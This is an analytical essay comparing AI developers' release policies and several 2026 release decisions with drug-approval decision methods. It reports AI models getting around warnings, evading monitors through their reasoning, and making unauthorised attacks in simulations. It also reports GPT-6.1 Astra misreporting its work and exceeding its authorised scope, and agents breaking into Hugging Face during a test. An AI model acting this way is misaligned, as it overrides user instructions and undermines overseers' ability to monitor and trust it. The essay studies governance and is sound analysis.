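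Drug companies also run controlled trials, which show what would have happened without the drug. AI researchers can do this for some questions, as Active Site did with its laboratory novices, but they can't randomly assign which countries have access to a model. Attackers also adapt to safeguards, so a failure rate measured before release may not last. The rate of PML changed too, rising after two years of treatment, but not because anyone was deliberately trying to get around the doctors' precautions.

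AI developers also usually supply the evidence and make the release decision themselves, whereas a drug company supplies most of the evidence but doesn't approve its own product. A weight that a company chooses for its own release therefore deserves more suspicion than the same weight chosen by a regulator, and the efalizumab meeting shows how much can depend on a single weight.

The most important difference is who bears the harm. Patients who take natalizumab get the benefit and run the risk of PML, so they have a strong claim to set the weights. If someone uses a model to make a weapon, the victims may never have used the model. Asking users how much risk they would accept would leave those people out, and one user's decision not to use the model wouldn't protect them in the way that refusing a drug protects a patient. The medical approach fits much better for harms that fall on users,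 such as those from bad medical advice.

Harms to third parties also add up differently. If twice as many patients take natalizumab, it prevents twice as many relapses and causes about twice as many cases of PML, so the balance for each patient stays the same. With an AI model, the chance of an epidemic may depend on whether a single capable attacker has access. Halving the number of users would then halve the benefit, but it might remove almost none of the danger or nearly all of it, depending on who lost access.

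## The written release rules of AI developers

Unlike drug companies, AI developers usually write their own release rules, and Anthropic and OpenAI both publish theirs. Each policy is a decision method because it determines which considerations count and which can outweigh others, though neither gives weights or a formula for combining criteria into a score. OpenAI compares each kind of risk with a standard and leaves benefits out. Anthropic's rule was similar until February 2026, when the company began to ask whether benefits justify the risks.

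### Why Anthropic gave up its fixed standard

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. This was a sorting rule, under which a model's usefulness could not make up for failing the standard. The policy did not define "acceptable" numerically.

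Version 3 dropped the promise, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, because the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore keeps two lists: measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and more demanding measures it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

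The argument works only if a pause would do little to slow rivals and Anthropic's presence makes those rivals safer. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, defends the second claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from someone with a large stake in the answer. Amodei also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so the net effect could be to raise or lower risk.

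A critic who accepts the whole argument could still object to the timing, because Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It could have kept the old standard and added an exception to use if rivals raced ahead. In Anthropic's defence, changing a rule early gives outsiders time to object, whereas first invoking an exception just before a launch looks like breaking a promise. But the new rule can seldom stop a release that Anthropic's executives want, as the old standard could have.

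### The risk-benefit determination

In early December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July, as current. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards for each of four threats: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, and the automation of AI research. They then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it and, if so, why.

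The last step makes the method compensatory, but Anthropic doesn't say how much benefit offsets a given amount of risk. In the invented release example, someone who puts a weight above about 0.51 on benefit would approve full release, and someone who puts a lower weight on it would choose limited release. Either could write a sincere risk-benefit determination, and the policy provides no way to tell which of them is wrong. Strictly, Anthropic promises only to explain its answer, not to hold a model back if the answer is no, although it would struggle to defend releasing a model after publishing that conclusion.

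Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release. When it launches a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't require it to weigh the benefits again. The determination therefore covers a collection of models on a given date and doesn't compare full release, limited release and withholding for any one of them.

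In its Risk Report covering Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic spends about four pages on the benefits of its own work as a leading AI company, such as making safer practices practical and informing the public about AI. It presents both the overall risk assessment and the risk-benefit determination on a single page.

A benefit of this kind is much the same whichever way the company releases a model, so it strongly favours release over hold but gives almost no guidance on how to release. The developer in the invented example could add a fifth criterion, the value of staying at the frontier, give it a fifth of the total weight, and score either kind of release at 100 and hold at 0. Limited release's lead over hold would then grow from 13 points to about 30, while its lead over full release would shrink only from 8 points to 6.4.

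A published break-even figure would make the determination easier to check. Suppose a release brought benefits worth $10 billion a year but could cause a catastrophe that would kill ten million people. At GovAI's rate of roughly $8 million per death, those benefits would justify at most a 1 in 8,000 chance of that catastrophe each year. Readers could then dispute the size of the benefit, the death toll or the rate, rather than only the general claim that benefits exceed risks.

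### Words in place of numbers

Anthropic's risk assessment does have a mathematical structure. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how the August 2026 report breaks down the risk from misaligned behaviour:

expected harm = chance that misalignment occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The cyber risk models described earlier have the same form, but Anthropic mostly describes the factors in words rather than numbers. *Risk Report* (2026) rates severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to mitigate any catastrophic harm from it. If "very unlikely" means a chance of 0.1% to 1%, and safeguards would fail 20% to 50% of the time, the chance of unprevented harm is between 0.02% and 0.5%. In the earlier example where a harmful release lost 10,000 units, release was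 worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below about 0.1%, so the report's wording could support either releasing the model or withholding it.

The factors also depend on one another. As thezvi points out, if pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has noticed it, the developer's monitoring has already failed, so its safeguards are less likely to stop the harm. An analyst who multiplied the factors using the safeguards' usual success rate would underestimate the risk. According to thezvi, Anthropic's argument supported a rating of "very low" risk, which the company raised to "low" to allow for uncertainty. This is a sensible precaution, but moving from "very low" to "low" doesn't show whether the allowance was large enough.

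### Approval and outside review

Internal experts draft the Risk Report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on the report and on any plans to develop or deploy models. After approving the report, they inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

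The Board and the Trust must also approve the report if marginal risk "plays a major role" in the case for going ahead. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what rival models already cause. In that case, Anthropic must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

An extra check is reasonable here because, as the earlier example of ten releases showed, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total keeps rising. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to say when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if its marginal risk is limited. However, the clause doesn't specify who judges whether marginal risk played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer judge this, they decide whether anyone else gets a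 vote.

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request one. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, and he thought it should request one next time.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of that report for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied on Anthropic's internal report alone and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers can't know how Anthropic would have treated a harsher review. A full review under the policy would avoid this problem, because the reviewers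 could publish anything except confidential information.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Version 3.4 still contains fixed standards for highly capable models, but they apply only in certain competitive situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
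| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These conditions remove one of the main advantages of sorting, because the result now depends on what rivals do. If Anthropic holds back a dangerous model because it is far ahead, and a rival then catches up, the duty to delay ends even though the model is as dangerous as before. In the second situation, a single careless competitor cancels the commitment, even if four others have excellent safeguards.

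Anthropic would reply that the conditions are meant to do this, since holding a model back achieves less when others offer the same abilities. That is true of misuse by people who could switch to a rival's model, but it is less convincing for misaligned behaviour inside Anthropic's own systems, which a rival's model doesn't make less likely.

The conditions also require evidence that may be hard to get. Companies keep unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will rarely have clear proof that nobody else is close. In doubtful cases, neither of the first two commitments applies, and Anthropic returns to the general weighing of risks and benefits.

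### Thresholds under revision

Anthropic published five versions of the policy between late February and early July 2026. Two of the revisions show how much can depend on the wording of a capability threshold.

In version 3.1, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts. According to thezvi, the revised threshold in version 3.3 depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 could not replace such experts, which addresses the new threshold. The model might still have met the old one, because a model that cannot replace an expert could still save a team of experts months of work.

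The threshold for automated research changed similarly. One criterion in version 3.1 was whether AI had become responsible for doubling the rate of progress, compared with the rate expected without AI's help. If progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI, but AI kept it steady, that criterion would be met because progress would be twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. Under version 3.4, a model doesn't cross the threshold if the overall rate is constant or slowing.

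Anthropic's reason for raising the threshold is that it should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, whereas a steady rate of progress may simply continue. But the rate stays steady only while causes of slowdown cancel out AI's contribution. If those causes stopped growing, the same AI would start to accelerate progress, and the developer would have less time to prepare. Because "highly capable" means past this threshold, raising it also postpones the compulsory outside review and the first two commitments about rivals.

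Neither revision shows bad faith. A threshold that is too broad forces a company to treat harmless models as dangerous, and Anthropic publishes its changes and reasons, which gives outsiders a dated record that helps them notice when a standard has moved. The Board has to approve each change after consulting the Trust. Still, thezvi expects developers to alter a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should sometimes honour it anyway and accept the consequences. That seems right, because a company under pressure to launch is a poor judge of whether a crossing is harmless. thezvi also credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with apparently good release decisions so far, so the worry is mainly about harder cases in the future.

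### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, one of two documents the company uses, was last updated in April 2025 as version 2 and has two capability thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version.

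The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. It divides three kinds of risk into tiers. The upper two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons closely follow the High and Critical thresholds.

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
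|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers what public sources offer, or helps with known methods | Adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating attacks on reasonably protected targets | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Works about as well as an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection |
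| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect evasion |

The framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, but OpenAI has not settled on tiers for it and considers monitoring after release a better protection than testing beforehand.

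Under OpenAI's rules, a good result in one risk category doesn't offset a bad one in another. A model in the top tier for cyberattacks needs strong safeguards even if it would be no help to a bioterrorist. The acceptance rule doesn't consider benefits to users. Within each category, however, OpenAI's staff weigh conflicting evidence. They use test score cutoffs set in advance as a first indication, then consult experts and attack the model themselves. The final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold is a "holistic judgment", so a strong result from one test can outweigh a weak one from another, and nobody outside the company can see how much weight each test gets.

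The result also depends on which risks the rules list. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes harms that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion in a single incident. A model that gave dangerous advice to vulnerable people might contribute to more deaths than that, one at a time, without clearly falling under these rules. thezvi thought it odd that Anthropic's core threats exclude cyberattacks. Both companies have other policies for harms outside these lists, such as Fable's cybersecurity filters, but those harms don't go through the same formal assessment.

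### How much residual risk is acceptable?

The tiers describe what a model can do, but the release decision depends on the residual risk. If that risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. The company also records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes might invalidate that reasoning. This is useful because staff then know in advance what should make them reopen a decision.

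OpenAI's rule has no reference profile. Suppose two models are in the same tier, and one answers 1 in 100 requests for help with weapons while the other answers 1 in 10,000. The rule doesn't specify whether both would pass, or neither, or only the safer one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, makes the same criticism. It finds that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

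A company that judges one risk acceptable and another unacceptable is already applying some limit, even if it doesn't publish one. One defence of not publishing it is that any figure would soon be out of date or would suggest more precision than the tests allow. But without a published limit, benefits can re-enter the decision unnoticed. Executives who badly want to launch a useful model may come to accept a somewhat higher residual risk, and the written justification would look the same as if they had never considered benefits.

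### Safety margins and the European code

OpenAI allows for error in its capability tests. It treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower limit on what the model can do, since users may later find better techniques. It has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule out that a model had crossed it.

This makes sense if missing a dangerous capability is much worse than adding needless safeguards. If it is 100 times as bad, then by the earlier arithmetic for release decisions, the developer should add the safeguards unless the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is below about 1%. OpenAI doesn't define how small a chance counts as "ruled out", but a limit of 10% would be about ten times too high under these assumptions.

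The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI's framework is partly meant to satisfy, makes safety margins a general requirement. Under the version published in July 2025, developers must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, or use other suitable criteria where tiers don't fit. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that understate what a model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. Developers may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

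The code also requires developers to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately. This addresses the earlier problem of hazards that are each acceptable alone but together pose too much risk. OpenAI's account of risk acceptance describes a review of the tiers in each category but gives no rule for combining them. The code doesn't give one either, and it lets each developer choose its own tiers and margins, so two companies could follow it and reach opposite decisions about identical models.

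### What a rival's release can change

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not increase.

That condition is stricter than it may seem. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting useful help from the rival's model and a 5% chance of getting it from OpenAI's. If the two chances are independent, the attacker has a 52.5% chance of getting help from at least one model. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until its model was also 50% likely to help, that chance would rise to 75%. Relaxing the safeguards would add no risk only if everyone who could misuse OpenAI's model could already get the same help elsewhere, for example from an equally capable model that anyone can download without safeguards.

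OpenAI's clause limits the effect of relaxing the rule, whereas Anthropic's provision on marginal risk mainly governs who must approve the decision and what the company must disclose. OpenAI's clause gives better protection if enforced honestly. But the company that wants to relax its safeguards also estimates whether doing so would increase risk, so adding Anthropic's requirement for further approval would strengthen OpenAI's clause.

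### Who decides, and when

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It assesses the residual risk and recommends to the company's leaders whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Amazon's procedure, described earlier, also ends with a decision by senior leaders. In both cases, executives decide after experts advise them, which resembles the division of labour the British guide recommends, except that here the executives' preferences are not written down.

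All these executives work for a company that may profit from the launch. The group at the efalizumab meeting recorded its disputed weight. By contrast, a reader of Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy can find out who made the decision but not how much weight they gave each criterion.

Some of the most important decisions now come before release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run, and announced that a framework for this was in preparation. The company had already paused its largest planned run that August. Such a pause fits OpenAI's existing framework, which requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical threshold.

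Anthropic's rule gives its leaders more discretion. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may choose to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and in November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei called the decision proactive and not a response to an incident. Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait. Discretion led to more caution in this case, but a later chief executive could use it to go ahead.

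The table compares the two companies' rules.

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, automated AI research | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Do benefits count? | Yes, in the risk-benefit determination | Not in the acceptance rule |
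| What can offset what? | Benefits can justify risks, at no stated rate | Safeguards can offset a dangerous capability, but benefits can't |
| Which standard must a model meet? | A strong safety argument or parity with rivals, but only in certain competitive situations | Residual risk within "acceptable levels", with no figure given |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the Board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
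| What can relax the rule? | An argument from marginal risk, the loss of a lead, or a revised threshold | A rival's high-risk release without comparable safeguards, if overall risk does not rise |
| Does the rule include weights? | No | No |

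## Four release decisions of 2026

Actual release decisions give some idea of how much weight companies give to the considerations in their written policies. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders before the public, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and then released GPT-6.2. The companies' actions are public, as are their stated reasons for most of these decisions. The decision rule they followed must be inferred in every case, and often several rules fit.

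### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme whose stated aim is to secure critical software. It could instead have released the model to everyone at once or withheld it from everyone. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) cite evidence of both benefit and danger. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before its public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated network break-in from start to finish.

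On this evidence, a decision for limited release could come from a weighted sum, or from a veto on full release followed by a choice between the remaining options. Landolt and colleagues offer a more specific rule based on timing. In their game, the developer moves first and decides how many weeks defenders have the new model before attackers get it. The developer can also give the model to both sides at once or to neither.

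A defender and an attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a shipped patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has.

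The table shows the average time each side needs for a single flaw, based on the paper's estimated success rates. It leaves out the attacker's option of working backwards from a patch.

| Release plan | Weeks until the defender ships a patch | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold Mythos from both (both use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Release Mythos to both | 10.2 | 7.1 |
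| Release Mythos to the defender first | 10.2 | 11.7 |

Releasing the model to both sides helps the attacker more, because it raises the estimated weekly chance of building an exploit from 14% to 26%. The patch comes before the exploit only if the defender gets the head start.

The developer's payoff is

defender's welfare − cost of delay per week × weeks that attackers wait

This is a weighted sum of two criteria, so immediate release would be best if the loss from delay were high enough. With two flaws and a loss of 0.05 per week of delay, where 1 is the damage from one fully exposed flaw in a week, the best head start is 24 weeks. It improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate public release, before subtracting the 1.2 lost to delay. If the weekly loss were more than about 0.145, a 24-week wait would be worse than none, though a shorter one might still be worthwhile.

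### How far to trust the game

Landolt and colleagues tested the result on four steps between successive models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. For each step, they drew 150 random sets of capabilities and solved the game again with one flaw. A head start was best in 80% of draws for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and in 95% for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The median head start for Mythos was 12 weeks, half as long as in the game with two flaws. The results therefore support giving some head start more strongly than they support any particular length.

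Only the capabilities varied between draws, so these percentages are not the probability that a head start is the right policy. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay, so they chose a value from the range in which the decision isn't trivial. In the Mythos case, however, a head start was best at every cost of delay they examined.

The capabilities are also uncertain. GPT-5.1 played the roles of five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. In each role, it read benchmark results and system cards and estimated the weekly chance of success at each step. The differences between the five sets of estimates determined how much the random draws varied. All five come from one language model and share its errors, so these differences probably understate the uncertainty. In SaferAI's study of cyber risk, a language model and human experts gave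 very different estimates.

Some of the game's other assumptions are less worrying. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which is unrealistic but makes the defender stronger under every release plan. The attacker cares only about doing damage, so the game probably overstates harm.

A more serious unstated assumption is that attackers have no other source of a similar model. If a rival releases one, or someone gets into the restricted model, the head start ends early. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), members of a Discord group worked out the web address of Anthropic's restricted model with the help of a contractor's access.

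The game also assumes that everyone eventually gets the same model, but Anthropic later gave Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted organisations. The closest plan in the game is a head start lasting all 48 weeks, but that would count the full loss from delay even though the public already had most of the benefit.

### GPT-6 Astra and a mixed set of results

OpenAI made a similar division when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got the model that day, and paying ChatGPT users got it over the following days. Everyone could use it to review and patch code, but it refused more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. A small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders. OpenAI could instead have released every ability to everyone, or kept the model for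 its own staff. Restricting only the dangerous abilities gives defenders a head start without making ordinary users wait. The game can't represent this option because it has a single release date.

The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures come from OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra*, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Criterion | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
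|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Score on office and computer tasks | 65.7% | 72.6% | Better |
| Dangerous capability | Score for turning known software flaws into attacks | 78.5% | 100% | More dangerous |
| Protection against misuse | Forbidden hacking requests refused despite jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% | Better |
| Misaligned behaviour | Unintended outcomes in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% | Better |
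| Misaligned behaviour | Tasks in which the model kept trying to get around a warning | 64% | 19% | Better |
| Monitoring | How easily monitors can use its written reasoning | – | – | Worse |

The benefit score depends on which test the developer chooses. Astra's score on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, rose from 18.1% to 41.4%, but its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, rose only from 60.9 to 61.2.

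The improvement in behaviour also varies with the test setup. In its launch post, OpenAI reports that unwanted behaviour on an internal computer-use test fell from 22.0% to 2.4%, a ninefold improvement. The system card's table of workplace tests shows a drop from 18.8% to 3.4%. The launch post's test used generic software so that OpenAI could compare other companies' models fairly, which may explain the difference. Both results are for models without the default instructions on when to ask a user for permission. With those instructions, the rate in the system card fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, less than a threefold improvement.

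A performance table should use the last pair, which is closest to the residual risk. The first pair is more useful for finding out whether training changed the model itself.

### Offsetting weaker monitoring

OpenAI said it released Astra because the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which matches its written rule for models at the Critical threshold. The decision is also consistent with a weighted sum, since most of the results improved, but not with a rule forbidding any decline in safety, because Astra was harder to monitor.

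OpenAI took the decline seriously but gave reasons for thinking it tolerable. The evidence for the decline came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. OpenAI had also added monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools. This reasoning appears compensatory, because it lets better behaviour make up for weaker monitoring, although OpenAI doesn't describe it that way.

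The two criteria are not independent. Astra drew fewer flags in simulated coding work, where flags were based on each model's written reasoning. A model that revealed less in its reasoning could draw fewer flags without behaving any better. Other tests measure what the model did, so the improvement probably isn't just a measurement error, but the flags deserve less weight than if monitoring had not become worse.

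OpenAI built a hacking exercise to tempt models into attacking systems outside their task. Sol attacked such systems 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. But on 28 September the AI Security Institute, an outside tester, reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Astra often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, which might make the result less alarming. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, was still concerned because Astra also attacked targets that it had described as real.

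The two results can both be true, because the tests presented different temptations. OpenAI had already added a warning to its system card on 9 September that finding no failures in its tests does not establish reliability elsewhere. Given both results, an analyst should enter Astra's safety from misaligned behaviour as a wide range instead of a single high score.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld before launch

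Also on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

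News outlets gave different accounts of OpenAI's decision. The Associated Press (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026) and Euronews (*OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns*, 2026) described it as a delay in their headlines. Gangwar wrote that OpenAI had cancelled the launch but might still release the model later. Jackson wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release but would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI abandoned one version and kept working on the base model. In sorting terms, GPT-6.1 would then be "unacceptable" and its base model "release only after changes".

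OpenAI could presumably have released GPT-6.1 to a small group first, as it had done with GPT-5.6. That would have helped less here than with hacking. Vetting keeps out people with bad intentions, but a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did can also harm well-meaning users.

### Veto or heavy weight?

A large enough gain in usefulness could have justified releasing GPT-6.1 if OpenAI gave heavy weight to honest reporting and staying within scope, but not if it treated them as vetoes. The decision alone doesn't show which it did, partly because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, so the benefit of release was only the improvement over that model.

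The table compares three rules on hypothetical models that would replace a predecessor with scores of 70 for benefit and 80 for trustworthy behaviour. The weighted sum gives the two criteria equal weight, so a new model must average more than 75.

| New model | Benefit | Behaviour | Weighted sum | Minimum of 70 for behaviour | No decline in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain, clear decline | 80 | 65 | Hold (72.5) | Hold | Hold |
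| Large gain, clear decline | 100 | 65 | Release (82.5) | Hold | Hold |
| Small gain, slight decline | 80 | 75 | Release (77.5) | Release | Hold |

If GPT-6.1 resembled the model in the top row, all three rules would have led to withholding it. The result would be the same for any weight on behaviour above 0.4.

The known details of the decision suggest different rules. A "bar" sounds like a fixed minimum, but the comparison with the predecessor suggests a rule against any decline. If OpenAI has a rule against declines, it doesn't apply to every criterion, because OpenAI went ahead with GPT-6 Astra despite the decline in monitoring.

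OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which misreported what it had done four times as often as GPT-6 Astra in tests designed to provoke dishonesty about coding work. If GPT-6.1 was more honest than Sol but less honest than Astra, it would have passed any fixed minimum for honesty that Sol passed. To stop GPT-6.1, OpenAI would have had to raise the minimum or use a different rule. Raising it could be reasonable, because a model that works longer without supervision can do more damage before anyone notices a false report.

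GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests would therefore be useful evidence. A document showing that the pass mark was set before testing would also support the idea of a veto, as would minutes showing that executives never discussed the size of the benefits. Minutes showing that they discussed the benefits and found the improvement too small would point to a weight. The most convincing evidence would be a later model with a similar decline and a much larger gain in usefulness, but outsiders may have to wait a long time for one.

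The commercial cost of the decision shows that OpenAI cared about these criteria, but not that it treated them as vetoes. Jackson notes that the announcement came a day before the company's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He also points to signs that investors were reacting badly to safety concerns about AI models, which makes it less likely that the announcement was a publicity stunt.

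Several researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. That comparison supports a veto, but he also said the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by the two criteria, and called for independent oversight.

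Jackson went further, arguing that a private company should not make this decision because rivals with strong financial incentives may choose differently. The uncertainty about OpenAI's rule strengthens his argument. If the rule gave deception a weight, the same executives could later release an equally deceptive model because it was more useful, and outsiders would not know that the standard had not changed.

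### GPT-6.2 and the same two criteria

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, seven weeks after it withheld GPT-6.1. It had said that later versions would use the same base model, so GPT-6.2 probably shares GPT-6.1's base model and fixes its problems. The two decisions are consistent with a sorting rule that has a middle category for models that need changes. They are also consistent with a weighted sum, if the repairs or new abilities raised the total enough.

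The system card's results on honest reporting and authorised scope can narrow this down, provided the comparison uses the same versions of the tests. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations on 22 September and published new figures for GPT-6 Astra, so the original figures from 3 September are the wrong baseline for those tests. The results would have the following implications:

- If GPT-6.2 is at least as good as GPT-6 Astra on both criteria, its release fits all three rules in the table of invented models.
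- If it is worse on either criterion, a rule against any decline can't explain both decisions.
- If it is no better than GPT-6.1 on both criteria, an unchanged minimum can't explain them either. OpenAI must then have given weight to the benefits or lowered the bar.

Better scores wouldn't prove that OpenAI had fixed the problem. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the cause. Stronger evidence would come from tests that OpenAI wrote after training, as it did for some of GPT-6 Astra's evaluations, or from outside testers who kept their tasks secret.

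### Holding back while staff use the model

Withholding a model from customers does not prevent it from harming the public while it is still inside the company. Earlier in 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the public model repository. Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, and that an unreleased model OpenAI has not named also played a key role. OpenAI has since deactivated the unnamed model.

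OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the models in the test had weaker safeguards than those its customers used. Limiting a model to internal use keeps out malicious customers and lets the developer shut the model down quickly. But staff may run models without the usual filters to measure what they can do, and may give them access to the company's code and computers.

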